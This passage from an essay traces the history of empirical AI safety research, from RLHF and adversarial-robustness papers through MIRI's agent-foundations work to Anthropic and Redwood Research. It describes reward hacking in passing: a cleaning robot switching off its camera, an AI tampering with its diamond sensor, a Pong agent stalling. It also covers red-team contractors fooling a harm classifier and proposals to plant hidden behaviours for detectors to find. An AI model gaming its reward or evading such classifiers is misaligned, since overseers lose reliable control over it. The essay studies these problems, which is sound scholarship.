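By that time, alignment researchers had already trained machines on feedback from real people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) presented a method intended for tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot demonstrate, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. The paper cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on the danger of giving machines the wrong objective.

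Three processes run at the same time. An agent acts in its environment and learns to maximise the reward predicted by a neural network, called the reward model. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better, or that the two are equally good or cannot be compared. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the person's answers so far.

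The link between rewards and answers is a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

**P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))**

Here r₁ and r₂ are the model's predicted rewards, summed over the first and second clips respectively. If r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is about 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

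Training reduces the loss, summed over all the comparisons:

**loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 beats 2) + μ₂ log P(2 beats 1) ]**

If the person prefers the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they prefer the second, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are one half. Comparisons the person declined to make are left out. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second, so a surprising answer changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, and they averaged the predictions of several reward models.

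"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real reward or score from the agent. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm read a sentence or two about each task, then compared pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, taking three to five seconds per pair. Each run needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

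With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. On one task, human answers worked significantly better than artificial answers calculated from the true reward, apparently because the contractors were told to favour a robot that stayed upright. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. Human answers helped the agent beat a standard algorithm at a driving game because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, a puzzle game whose short clips are confusing to watch.

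The researchers then tried behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, in under an hour. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons.

Some of these results have less evidence behind them than they appear to. Each result with real human feedback came from a single run, and Christiano and colleagues trained the backflip themselves, while one of them supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks. But the paper has the marks of a proper experiment. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that their way of choosing which clips to show worsened performance on some tasks. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

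The table compares who supplied the human behaviour or judgements in the main experiments on reward learning.

| Year | Work | Source of the human data |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Abbeel and Ng | One of the authors, driving for two minutes per style |
| 2009 | Knox and Stone | Nine trainers for Tetris and 19 for mountain car |
| 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A program |
| 2017 | Fisac and colleagues | A program |
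| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Contractors and some of the authors |
| 2018 | Malik and colleagues | A program, and 12 people in a pilot study |

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they took their basic approach from Akrour and colleagues and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson and colleagues. They replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks and had people compare short clips instead of whole attempts. The clips let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, for less than ten times as much human time. They also credit TAMER with learning a reward function from human feedback, though in much simpler settings. They argue that their method is affordable, putting the computing for an Atari game at about $25 and the labour for 5,000 comparisons at about $36.

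Christiano and colleagues mention CIRL more briefly, saying that their method could be seen as a special case of it in which the human can only state preferences. The algorithm would be the same without that remark, but it could hardly exist without the comparison methods of 2011 to 2014. The experiment that later led to training chatbots on human feedback therefore grew out of academic work that was already experimental, and CIRL contributed little more than a way of describing the problem.

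## How academic work came to be called safety research

P2 holds that the early academic experiments were safety research. Their authors mostly gave other reasons for the work, such as security or generalisation, so a historian who counts these papers as AI safety applies a category the authors did not use.

Applying a category from the 2020s to earlier work is risky because it favors work that resembles the field of the 2020s and leaves out projects that led nowhere. The remaining work looks like a single line of research with a shared goal, even if many of the people involved had never heard of one another.

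### For safety, useful for safety, filed under safety

Researchers do a piece of work *for* safety if they want to prevent harm from AI systems and say so at the time. Work is *useful* for safety if its results help prevent such harm, whatever the researchers' motives. Later writers *file* work under safety when they list it as part of the field.

Usefulness is too weak a test for P2. It would count the inventors of calculus as safety researchers, because attacks on neural networks and defences against them both rely on gradients.

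Classifying a paper as AI safety research today doesn't show that it was considered safety research when it was published. In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini name anomaly detection as part of AI safety, and one of their three examples is a survey from 2009. That is harmless in a paper about the current field, but a timeline built from such footnotes would show AI safety researchers publishing surveys in 2009. The definition they defend is stricter than the footnote because it requires a project to be "aimed at" reducing harm from AI, so whether the survey qualifies depends on why it was written.

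P2 therefore depends on work done for safety, and the spam papers are weak examples. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) consider a spam filter that blocks an important email and conclude that the harm is too delayed and hypothetical to be a safety issue. Dalvi and colleagues mainly worried about spam getting through, which is usually even less serious.

Researchers disagree about whether work on deliberate attacks counts as safety research. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding *unintended* harm, so work on spammers' tricks would count as security research. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016, first published in 2015), however, treats security as one of four parts of making AI robust. On that view, Biggio and colleagues' attack on detectors of malicious PDF files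 could reasonably count as safety research, since a detector that misses such a file can let an intruder into a hospital's computers.

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment aimed to reproduce whatever the demonstrator wanted, so the method learned to cause collisions about as readily as to avoid them. Reproducing what a demonstrator wants is useful for safety and for almost anything else a robot might do, though the collisions make this experiment look more like safety research.

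### A call to arms in 1994

Some academics wrote about safety early on. Weld and Etzioni (1994) named their paper *The First Law of Robotics* after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They subtitled it "a call to arms" and asked how to build agents that avoid doing harm while following orders. One of their examples is a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

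Their main proposal was a type of constraint called dont-disturb, which forbids an agent from making certain true statements false. Formally, a plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every way θ of filling in the variables in C,

**if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ**

W₀ describes the world at the start, Wⱼ describes it after step j, and ⊨ means "makes true". Suppose C says that a file f either exists on disk or has a copy on tape. The agent wants to delete paper.tex, which has no copy. Before adding the deletion to its plan, the agent works out when the deletion would make C false, which is whenever no copy exists. It then has four options:

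1. *Disavow* the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. The file still exists, so this fails.
2. *Confront* it, if the action has the bad effect only under some condition that the agent can prevent. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
3. *Evade* it, by making the other half of C true. The agent can copy the file to tape first.
4. *Refuse* to add the action, and look for another way to free space.

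Weld and Etzioni call an agent "safe" if it is guaranteed to obey every dont-disturb constraint, even when ordered to violate one. A weaker constraint, restore, requires the agent to clean up after itself, but orders override it.

This work was plainly done for safety, ten years before the spam papers, but it is theoretical. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows everything about its starting situation, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. They mention cases they had looked into but report no measurements, and their agent does not learn. Their paper therefore fails P1 on the point where the spam papers pass. The priority claim requires work that was both experimental and done for safety, so combining one paper's experiments with another's motive does not support it.

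### New names for old techniques, 2015–17

Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark quoted Weld and Etzioni's warning 21 years later. Their article grew out of a 2015 conference and was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Only Russell had a career in mainstream AI research. Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Tegmark, a physicist, was president of the Future of Life Institute.

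They divided robustness into four problems:

- *Verification:* proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- *Validity:* making sure that a system which meets them does not behave badly anyway.
- *Security:* preventing deliberate manipulation.
- *Control:* keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) discusses each problem twice, once for existing systems and once for much more capable ones. Under long-term validity, it suggests inverse reinforcement learning as a way to give powerful systems human values, and cites Russell's own papers from 1998 and 2000. Russell was well placed to judge the uses of his work, but this was his view in 2015, not necessarily when he wrote those papers. Under long-term security, the paper suggests that anomaly detection could help to contain a dangerous system.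 It does not discuss adversarial examples, although Szegedy and colleagues' paper on them had been out for over a year, so it did not yet bring together all the academic work that was later called safety research.

Kush Varshney of IBM approached safety from engineering. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) uses a borrowed, general definition of safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty about harmful events. He knew of no earlier analysis that had applied such a definition to machine learning. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, while uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown, for instance because the training data differs from the conditions in which people will use the system.

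Ordinary training minimises average error on the training data, which deals with risk but not uncertainty. Varshney suggested that researchers could build in something like an engineer's safety margin by choosing the model h that minimises

**max_θ [ R(h, θ) − R\*(θ) ]**

Here θ is the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) is the model's average error under them, and R\*(θ) is the lowest error any model could achieve if the conditions were known. Suppose a driving system's training data is 95% clear roads and 5% snow. Model A misjudges 1% of scenes on clear roads and 20% in snow, while model B misjudges 3% and 10%. A's average error is 1.95% and B's is 3.35%, so ordinary training selects A. If the lowest achievable error is 1% on clear roads and 8% in snow, A's error exceeds it by up to 12 percentage points and B's by 2, so the margin rule selects B.

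The rule was not new. When Varshney and Alemzadeh repeated it later in 2016, they cited work on robust classification from 2001 and 2010. They added a reason to call it safety. They also limited safety to harms above some threshold of severity, which would exclude much academic work. Varshney's earlier paper had counted medical diagnosis and prison sentencing as safety problems, but not speech transcription or the choice of news stories.

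Thomas Dietterich made a similar case under a different name. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the published version of his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he argued that AI was not yet robust enough for self-driving cars, surgery, power grids or weapons. His later slides, *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024), list Eric Horvitz's 2008 presidential address before his own, so concern about AI in unpredictable settings was not new in 2016 either.

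The address lists eight ideas that AI researchers were already pursuing, from robust optimisation to anomaly detection. It also describes experiments. Dietterich's group had built a system that sorted images of freshwater insects and similar animals into 54 categories, and it forced every leaf, twig or unfamiliar species into one of them. When the researchers tried rejecting low-confidence images, they wrongly rejected more than 20% of the familiar animals and accepted the same share of the unfamiliar objects. In a later test, a detector trained on the letters A and B had to recognise other letters as new. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

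One research group thus studied the same problem first in work on insects and later in work on surgery. Dietterich called it robustness, but his funder, the Future of Life Institute, classed his work on anomaly detection as safety research. The institute had recommended $200,000 for the project, and Kumar (2016), writing for the institute in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, lists it under "AI Safety Research".

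### Workshops

Conference workshops show the same difference in names. In April 2016 Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, announced the workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" for 23 June at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, though it may not have been the first of its kind. Steinhardt's call for papers, *CfP* (2016), asked how to be confident that a system would keep performing well when its inputs changed, perhaps because of an attacker.

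Steinhardt organised a second edition at NIPS the same year with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, David Duvenaud of Toronto and Percy Liang of Stanford. The new call, also headed *CfP*, listed value learning and monitoring alongside changes in the data, and acknowledged support from Open Philanthropy. The official abstract, NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, mentions the safety of self-driving cars and surgical assistants, but describes the workshop's purpose as strengthening "reliability engineering". However, one of the sponsors, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), described the workshop's 29 papers as "cutting-edge papers in AI safety" and said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field".

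In both cases, the funders were quicker than the researchers to use the word "safety", though two cases are not many. Academics may have avoided the word because their colleagues associated it with science fiction, or the funders may have had a cause to promote, or both.

The third edition, at ICML in 2017, kept the title *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, but a workshop at the ICLR conference in New Orleans on 6 May 2019 was called "Safe ML". Its eight organisers included Silvia Chiappa and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, with others from Oxford, Cambridge and ETH Zürich. About 100 people came, according to the Future of Life Institute (2019). The papers ranged from an experiment on blocking an agent's catastrophic actions to a proposal for a private market in AI regulation. ICLR advertised a talk on "adversarial examples and alignment" by Ian Goodfellow, who in 2014 had presented adversarial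 examples as a puzzle about how networks generalise.

In February 2021, the word "safety" still had no settled meaning. *AI Development for the Public Interest*, published that month, describes AI safety as a young field that arose to address the danger of human extinction. It notes that the field had regular workshops at larger conferences but no conference of its own.

### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

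Seven months later, Hendrycks and colleagues used the word much more broadly. Their definition includes rare failures of existing systems as well as long-term risks. Their agenda concentrates on problems that more capable systems would make worse, or that seemed likely to become harder during the 2020s. The table lists the agenda's four areas, with one proposal from each and some of the older work cited there.

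| Area | Aim | One proposal | Older work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attackers and rare events | Test models against attacks whose form nobody has specified in advance | Biggio and colleagues (2013); Szegedy and colleagues (2013) |
| Monitoring | Spot hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities | Plant hidden behaviours in models and check that detectors find them | Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) |
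| Alignment | Represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify | Regularly test learned reward functions for loopholes an agent could exploit | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers in the setting where people use the systems | Score forecasting tools on major past events, using only earlier data | Lane and Brodley (1997), on anomaly detection |

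Hendrycks and colleagues present the agenda as a "revised and expanded" version of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written with five years of hindsight. Robustness and parts of alignment extend themes from the 2016 list. Systemic safety widens the scope to the people and institutions around a system, for example by using machine learning to find software flaws. The agenda also adds problems that arose with very large models, such as abilities their makers did not expect, and gives GPT-3, released the year before, as one example.

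Hendrycks and colleagues describe the agenda's focus as "empirical ML research avenues" only in the section on systemic safety, where they explain why they leave policy work to others. They give their expected readership as the reason and do not argue that experiments are better than theory. Most of the proposals would need experiments, since they call for benchmarks, detectors and simulated environments. An exception is the problem of working out what people should value, for which Hendrycks and colleagues say "we will need philosophical analysis".

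The agenda is an argument when judged by what could overturn its main claims. It reports no new experiments and relies on results that were already published, some of them many years earlier. So 2021 is a reasonable date for when the academic strands came together under one name, but a poor one for when they became empirical, since Biggio and colleagues had reported their attacks eight years before.

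### Can a field be older than its name?

A defender of P2 could reply that none of this matters, because people can work in a field before anyone names it. Hendrycks and colleagues, making a different point, note that nobody asks for "safe bridges", because everyone assumes that a bridge should be safe. An engineer who makes sure a bridge will not fall down is doing safety work, whatever she calls it. Perhaps someone who made a spam filter withstand attack in 2004 was doing safety work too.

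The reply is right that a missing label proves little, but a resemblance alone doesn't show that the field already existed. The earlier researchers should have worked on the same problem, produced results that later researchers built on, and had a purpose they would recognise in the later field.

Robustness researchers worked on the same problem in 2004 as in 2021. They were trying to make a classifier withstand an opponent who studies it, though the earlier classifiers sorted emails and the later ones sorted photographs.

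The citations give mixed evidence of continuity. In a single sentence on how easily attackers can fool learning systems, Hendrycks and colleagues cite both Biggio's group and Szegedy's, whose lines of work had started separately. But their 210 references include neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Lowd and Meek, so the spam papers are connected to the agenda mainly through Biggio's group.

The reply fails because a bridge engineer wants to prevent deaths, whereas the spam researchers wanted filters that kept working. Their subject also had its own name. The 2004 and 2005 papers are called *Adversarial Classification* and *Adversarial Learning*. By 2021 the subject had become so popular that Hendrycks and colleagues gave adversarial robustness their lowest rating for neglect, which they reserved for the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Safety researchers adopted the field after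 it was already established.

Work on verifying neural networks is a better candidate for early academic safety research than work on spam filters. Russell and colleagues cite three such works from 2006 to 2010, including a book on using neural networks in high-assurance systems, where failure is unacceptable. People who do this work are much closer to the bridge engineer. But verification usually means proving something about a system, so one would have to check whether each work's conclusions depend on experiments.

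Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 experiments are the first of the robustness and anomaly-detection experiments described earlier that clearly meet the strict form of P2. Defending the 2004 date requires weakening P2 to say that academics were experimenting on problems that safety researchers later took up. That is true, but it shows only that academics worked on these problems first, not that they were the first to do safety research.

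## When the alignment community turned to experiments

Academics were running experiments on some of the alignment community's problems well before 2016. They were ahead of that community only if P3 is true, that is, if the community's work was mainly theoretical until later. Much of the evidence for P3 comes from MIRI, the community's oldest research organisation, which deliberately put theory first.

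### Why MIRI put theory first

MIRI announced its first technical agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), was mostly about mathematical and philosophical research on idealised agents, which MIRI later called agent foundations. One problem it posed was how a machine should learn about a world that contains the machine itself.

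Soares and Fallenstein began their case for theory with a 2002 experiment. Bird and Layzell had used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeatedly varying the best ones, to make an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on its board as a radio to amplify a signal from a nearby computer. Bird and Layzell would not have discovered this possibility if they had tested their designs on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expected a machine cleverer than its testers to find far stranger ways to reach its goal, so passing even extensive tests would not show that it was safe. Where mistakes could kill people, they wrote, "it is crucial that the theory come first".

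Alignment researchers wanted to understand exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve and why they should expect that particular system to solve it. They could start on the first question immediately, but the second had to wait until someone built a smarter-than-human machine.

*MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015) uses chess as a model for how theory might lead to a practical program. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations. That tree is far too big for any real computer, and by MIRI's count it took another 46 years for a practical program to beat the world champion. But a programmer who understands the tree at least knows what a practical program's shortcuts are meant to approximate.

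MIRI therefore looked for problems that would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler". Suppose you had a computer the size of Jupiter and wanted it only to make as much diamond as possible. If you rewarded it whenever a sensor reported diamond, its best plan would be to tamper with the sensor. To make real diamond, it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it discovered that atoms are made of smaller things. Nobody knew how to write that program, even with unlimited computing power.

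MIRI called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient", but some readers objected to putting theory first. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities it was about existed, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The reply defended the comparison with chess but granted that a practical chess program is much easier to write with a computer to run it on.

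The commenter had a point, because Shannon knew the rules of chess, whereas nobody in 2014 knew what kind of machine advanced AI would be. MIRI responded by choosing problems that it thought would matter whatever the design. That approach is reasonable, but it is hard to check whether the problems matter without a design to try them on.

### MIRI's two attempts at something else

MIRI's research was more varied than its reputation suggests. In May 2016, it announced that half its research team would spend at least a year studying what would follow if techniques like present-day machine learning led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can (MIRI, 2016). The new programme covered eight research problems. One was how a classifier could detect when its training data does not settle a case. If every training picture with a tank shows a cloudy day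 and every one without a tank shows a sunny day, the classifier should request help with a picture of a tank in sunshine. Another was how to get a machine trained on 100 example burritos to make more without drifting towards tiny ones that are cheaper but still technically burritos.

The announcement thanked Christiano for some of the initial ideas, and thanked Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for discussion. With two others, these four wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared the following month. So the people behind the two agendas were already talking to each other.

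MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compared the approaches that July. Agent foundations started with the least understood long-term problems, because those seemed likely to need the most work. *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems, because those were the easiest for existing researchers to take up. MIRI's new agenda fell between the two.

MIRI's programme was still theoretical, and MIRI described it that way. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) reports that MIRI soon cut the programme back after finding it "less obviously tractable" than its other work, and that the programme's researchers moved to other projects. An outside assessment, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, concluded that the change of direction was smaller in practice than the announcement suggested.

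The second attempt, in 2017, is more of a problem for P3. That year MIRI took on projects with "a much greater reliance on hands-on programming work and experimentation" and began training and recruiting software engineers. It could afford the new projects because it had raised about $5.8 million, more than two and a half times its 2016 total.

Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI's engineers were building software to test its researchers' intuitions. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments used to train neural networks. The goal was still what Soares called "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He warned that the programs would not be classifying images any time soon, and that anyone bored by MIRI's mathematics would probably be bored by its code. He also admitted that the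 evidence of progress was mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

Outsiders cannot tell how empirical this work was, because MIRI kept most of it private. MIRI graded its public progress for 2017 in theoretical categories such as decision theory, and the results it listed were largely theorems and conceptual arguments. A historian who relied on publications would therefore conclude that MIRI had not changed. Surveys of leading economics journals missed empirical work in much the same way.

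MIRI's experiment with new directions did not last. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress, and Soares concluded that the new directions had "largely failed", a judgment MIRI (2020) repeated on LessWrong.

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI moved policy and communications ahead of technical research because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time, and governments had become more willing to listen. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said it would keep supporting some technical programmes. Later that year, a member of its communications staff, replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), described the remaining alignment research as "much less than before". At least one person at MIRI, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities. She argued in a footnote to the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that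 it should hire more empirical researchers.

MIRI's record supports P3 up to 2016. After that, its record doesn't represent the rest of the community well, because MIRI moved from theory to private experiments and then to policy, and hardly anyone else did.

### The case for 2016–17

*What just happened?* traces the change mainly through Christiano's public writing. In his post *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), he asked what would follow if people built AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called such a system "prosaic AGI". Research that assumes AGI will be built this way, and so will resemble present machine learning, came to be known as prosaic alignment.

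He was arguing against two groups. One thought nobody could do useful work before knowing what powerful AI would look like. But if present methods might be enough to build it, researchers already had something to study. The other group thought making a prosaic AGI safe was probably infeasible. *What just happened?* suggests that MIRI used this as a reason to try building a different kind of AGI itself.

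The essay's main criticism is that Christiano treated prosaic alignment as an alternative to understanding intelligence. A theory of agents might help to align a neural network that somebody else had built without such a theory. That seems right, so a researcher could accept Christiano's forecast and keep working on agent foundations. His argument made experiments on present systems relevant to advanced AI, but it did not show that experiments were the best way to make progress.

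Amodei and colleagues made the more direct case for experiments in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They thought that talk of superintelligence often became imprecise, and that one could discuss accidents productively without it. They chose problems "ready for experimentation today" and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- *Negative side effects:* it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
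- *Reward hacking:* it earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- *Scalable oversight:* it should bin a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone, and it can only occasionally ask people what they want.
- *Safe exploration:* it tries out ways of mopping, and one of them involves an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift:* it takes habits that were safe in an office to a factory floor.

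Their treatment of side effects shows how far they got by argument alone. An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing things, so that the robot maximises

**task reward − λ · d(s, s₀)**

where s₀ is the state of the office at the start, s is its state now, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The trouble is that the office also changes when somebody eats a sandwich, so the robot has a reason to stop them. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered replacing s₀ with the state the office would be in if the robot had done nothing. This is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box. The result also depends on the choice of d, which might treat a spinning fan as constant or as constantly changing.

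Another idea was to limit how much influence the robot could have, using a standard measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. That measure counts distinguishable outcomes, regardless of how much they matter. For example, a button that can cut power to a million homes has two settings, so controlling it counts as one bit of influence.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed modest experiments. For distributional shift, it suggested training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence matched its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran similar speech tests within months. For safe exploration, it proposed a set of toy environments with many different kinds of trap, so that an agent could not do well by learning the quirks of a single trap.

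"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" closes by contrasting its approach with that of the "futurist community". Amodei and colleagues remarked that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not focused much on modern machine learning, and thought their own approach would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. The contrast is good evidence for P3 because it dates from the time, but it makes the two camps look further apart than they were, since co-author Paul Christiano had ties to MIRI.

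The following year, DeepMind researchers released *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of eight toy environments in which an agent moves around a small grid. The agent receives an ordinary reward, while a second score, hidden from the agent, records whether it behaved as the designers wanted. In one environment, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out. Leike and colleagues tested two well-known learning algorithms, and neither solved the environments satisfactorily.

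In half of the environments this was close to inevitable, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about, such as the box, and an agent that learns only from reward cannot know what is missing. Those tests are closer to illustrative simulations. In the other four, the reward matches the hidden score, and the agent has to cope with hazards or changed conditions. The algorithms might have managed that, so these tests were real experiments, though small ones.

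The gridworlds and the human-preferences paper from OpenAI and DeepMind show that the alignment community had begun running experiments by 2017. Leaving out people who belonged to both groups, such as Christiano, makes little difference to this date. The gridworlds, which Future of Life Institute co-founder Victoria Krakovna helped write, would still count, as would MIRI's private programming work.

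### The case for 2020–22

Despite a handful of experimental papers, experiments were not yet the normal way of working in 2018, and much of the discussion was still about proposals. *What just happened?* describes three similar proposals for how people might supervise machines more capable than themselves. The most discussed was Christiano's iterated amplification, which would combine many systems trained to imitate people into a more capable one. Geoffrey Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other, and Jan Leike proposed using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. According to the essay, these ideas were almost immediately "decoupled" from their inventors' daily work, which was training models on human feedback.

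Most of the early experiments used games or simulated robots. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the same approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to text. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to make a model continue a passage in a chosen style. Summarization took 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The human judges liked the summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the judges were relying on simple rules of thumb that the models had learned to satisfy.

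Experiments on language models were already under way a year before GPT-3 came out in 2020, but GPT-3 was capable enough to make them much more interesting. *What just happened?* reports that Amodei had wanted larger models partly for this reason. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted one strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving later recalled that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and decided to make the models stronger.

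By 2022, OpenAI had used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. ChatGPT followed later that year and drew on the same techniques.

*What just happened?* finds little in this work that a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done differently. The spam researchers produced results that were useful for safety without aiming at it, whereas the OpenAI researchers said that safety was part of their purpose, and people still dispute whether their results helped. A historian who defines alignment research by the researchers' purpose has to exclude the spam papers and include InstructGPT, even if InstructGPT turns out to have done more harm than good.

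Two organisations founded in 2021 started with experiments on language models. One was Anthropic, set up by Amodei and other former OpenAI staff. Its early paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of teaching a model to behave well. Training on ranked examples worked much better than imitating good ones, and the advantage often grew with model size.

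The other organisation was Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley. Its *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) asked how close to zero researchers could push the rate of one failure. A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. The researchers could make the classifier very strict without noticeably making the stories worse. On ordinary inputs, filtering cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the smallest rate the researchers could measure.

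They then paid contractors to write passages that would fool the classifier, and retrained it on the ones that did. Goodfellow and colleagues had done something similar with handwritten digits in 2014, using a formula instead of contractors. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find a new passage that fooled the classifier. The software tool suggested which words to change.

| Contractor's method | Before retraining | After retraining |
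|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With a software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The retraining did not make the classifier worse on ordinary stories, and it doubled the time the contractors needed for a successful attack. But they kept succeeding, and the improvement was against the kinds of attack the classifier had trained on. That is a disappointing result for a project about failures that must never happen. The experiment is also a clear example of empirical work, since the retraining could have achieved nothing or stopped the contractors altogether.

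### How participants date the change

Three accounts from 2026 date the alignment community's turn to experiments differently. *What just happened?* places it in about late 2015, Krueger places it in 2020, and a chronology compiled from several hundred documented events places it in 2020–21, calling those years "the prosaic turn". Burden, writing in 2023, starts the modern period shortly after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. He credits the book with attracting talent and money, and deep learning with showing researchers what advanced AI might look like.

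Applying the three thresholds removes most of the disagreement. The table separates when a reason for experiments was stated from when it was accepted, because several years passed between the two.

| Threshold | Date for the alignment community | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2017 at the latest | Gridworlds; training on human preferences |
| Reason stated | 2016 | Amodei and colleagues; Christiano on prosaic AGI |
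| Reason widely accepted | About 2021–22, with prominent dissenters | Anthropic and Redwood start from experiments; Cotra's 2022 comment |
| Majority of papers | Probably between 2018 and 2022 | Participants' memories, which are no substitute for a count |

Krueger and *What just happened?* hardly disagree, because they describe different people. The essay is about how alignment researchers' thinking developed, while Krueger mainly describes the other AI researchers whom language models drew in. His date could therefore be exactly right and still be little evidence of when the alignment community changed.

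The chronology and the essay describe the same community, and both use the word "prosaic". Christiano's post on prosaic AGI made the argument about four years before it prevailed, in what the chronology calls the "prosaic turn". The essay also contains evidence of a delay. Its author remembers Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that simply scaling up existing methods might lead to AGI in about six years. Almost nobody there agreed except Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. People who doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI had less reason to think experiments on existing models would help.

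People still disagree about what caused the change. If Christiano and Amodei persuaded the community, 2016 is the important year and language models only made their programme easier to carry out. If people changed their minds because of the models, the papers of 2016 were early statements of a view that most of the community would have reached by 2021 anyway. The timing somewhat favours the second explanation, since the organisations built around experiments mostly came after GPT-3. But the founders of Anthropic had argued for experiments since before GPT-3 existed, and some of them built GPT-3, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

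### Did the theorists turn, or were they outnumbered?

A good objection to calling this a turn is that the theorists of 2014 did not become experimenters. Yudkowsky and Soares remained sceptical, and MIRI wrote in its strategy update that it saw most of the field as working on matters "orthogonal to the core difficulties". On this view, the community's apparent change of mind came from the many engineers who joined it.

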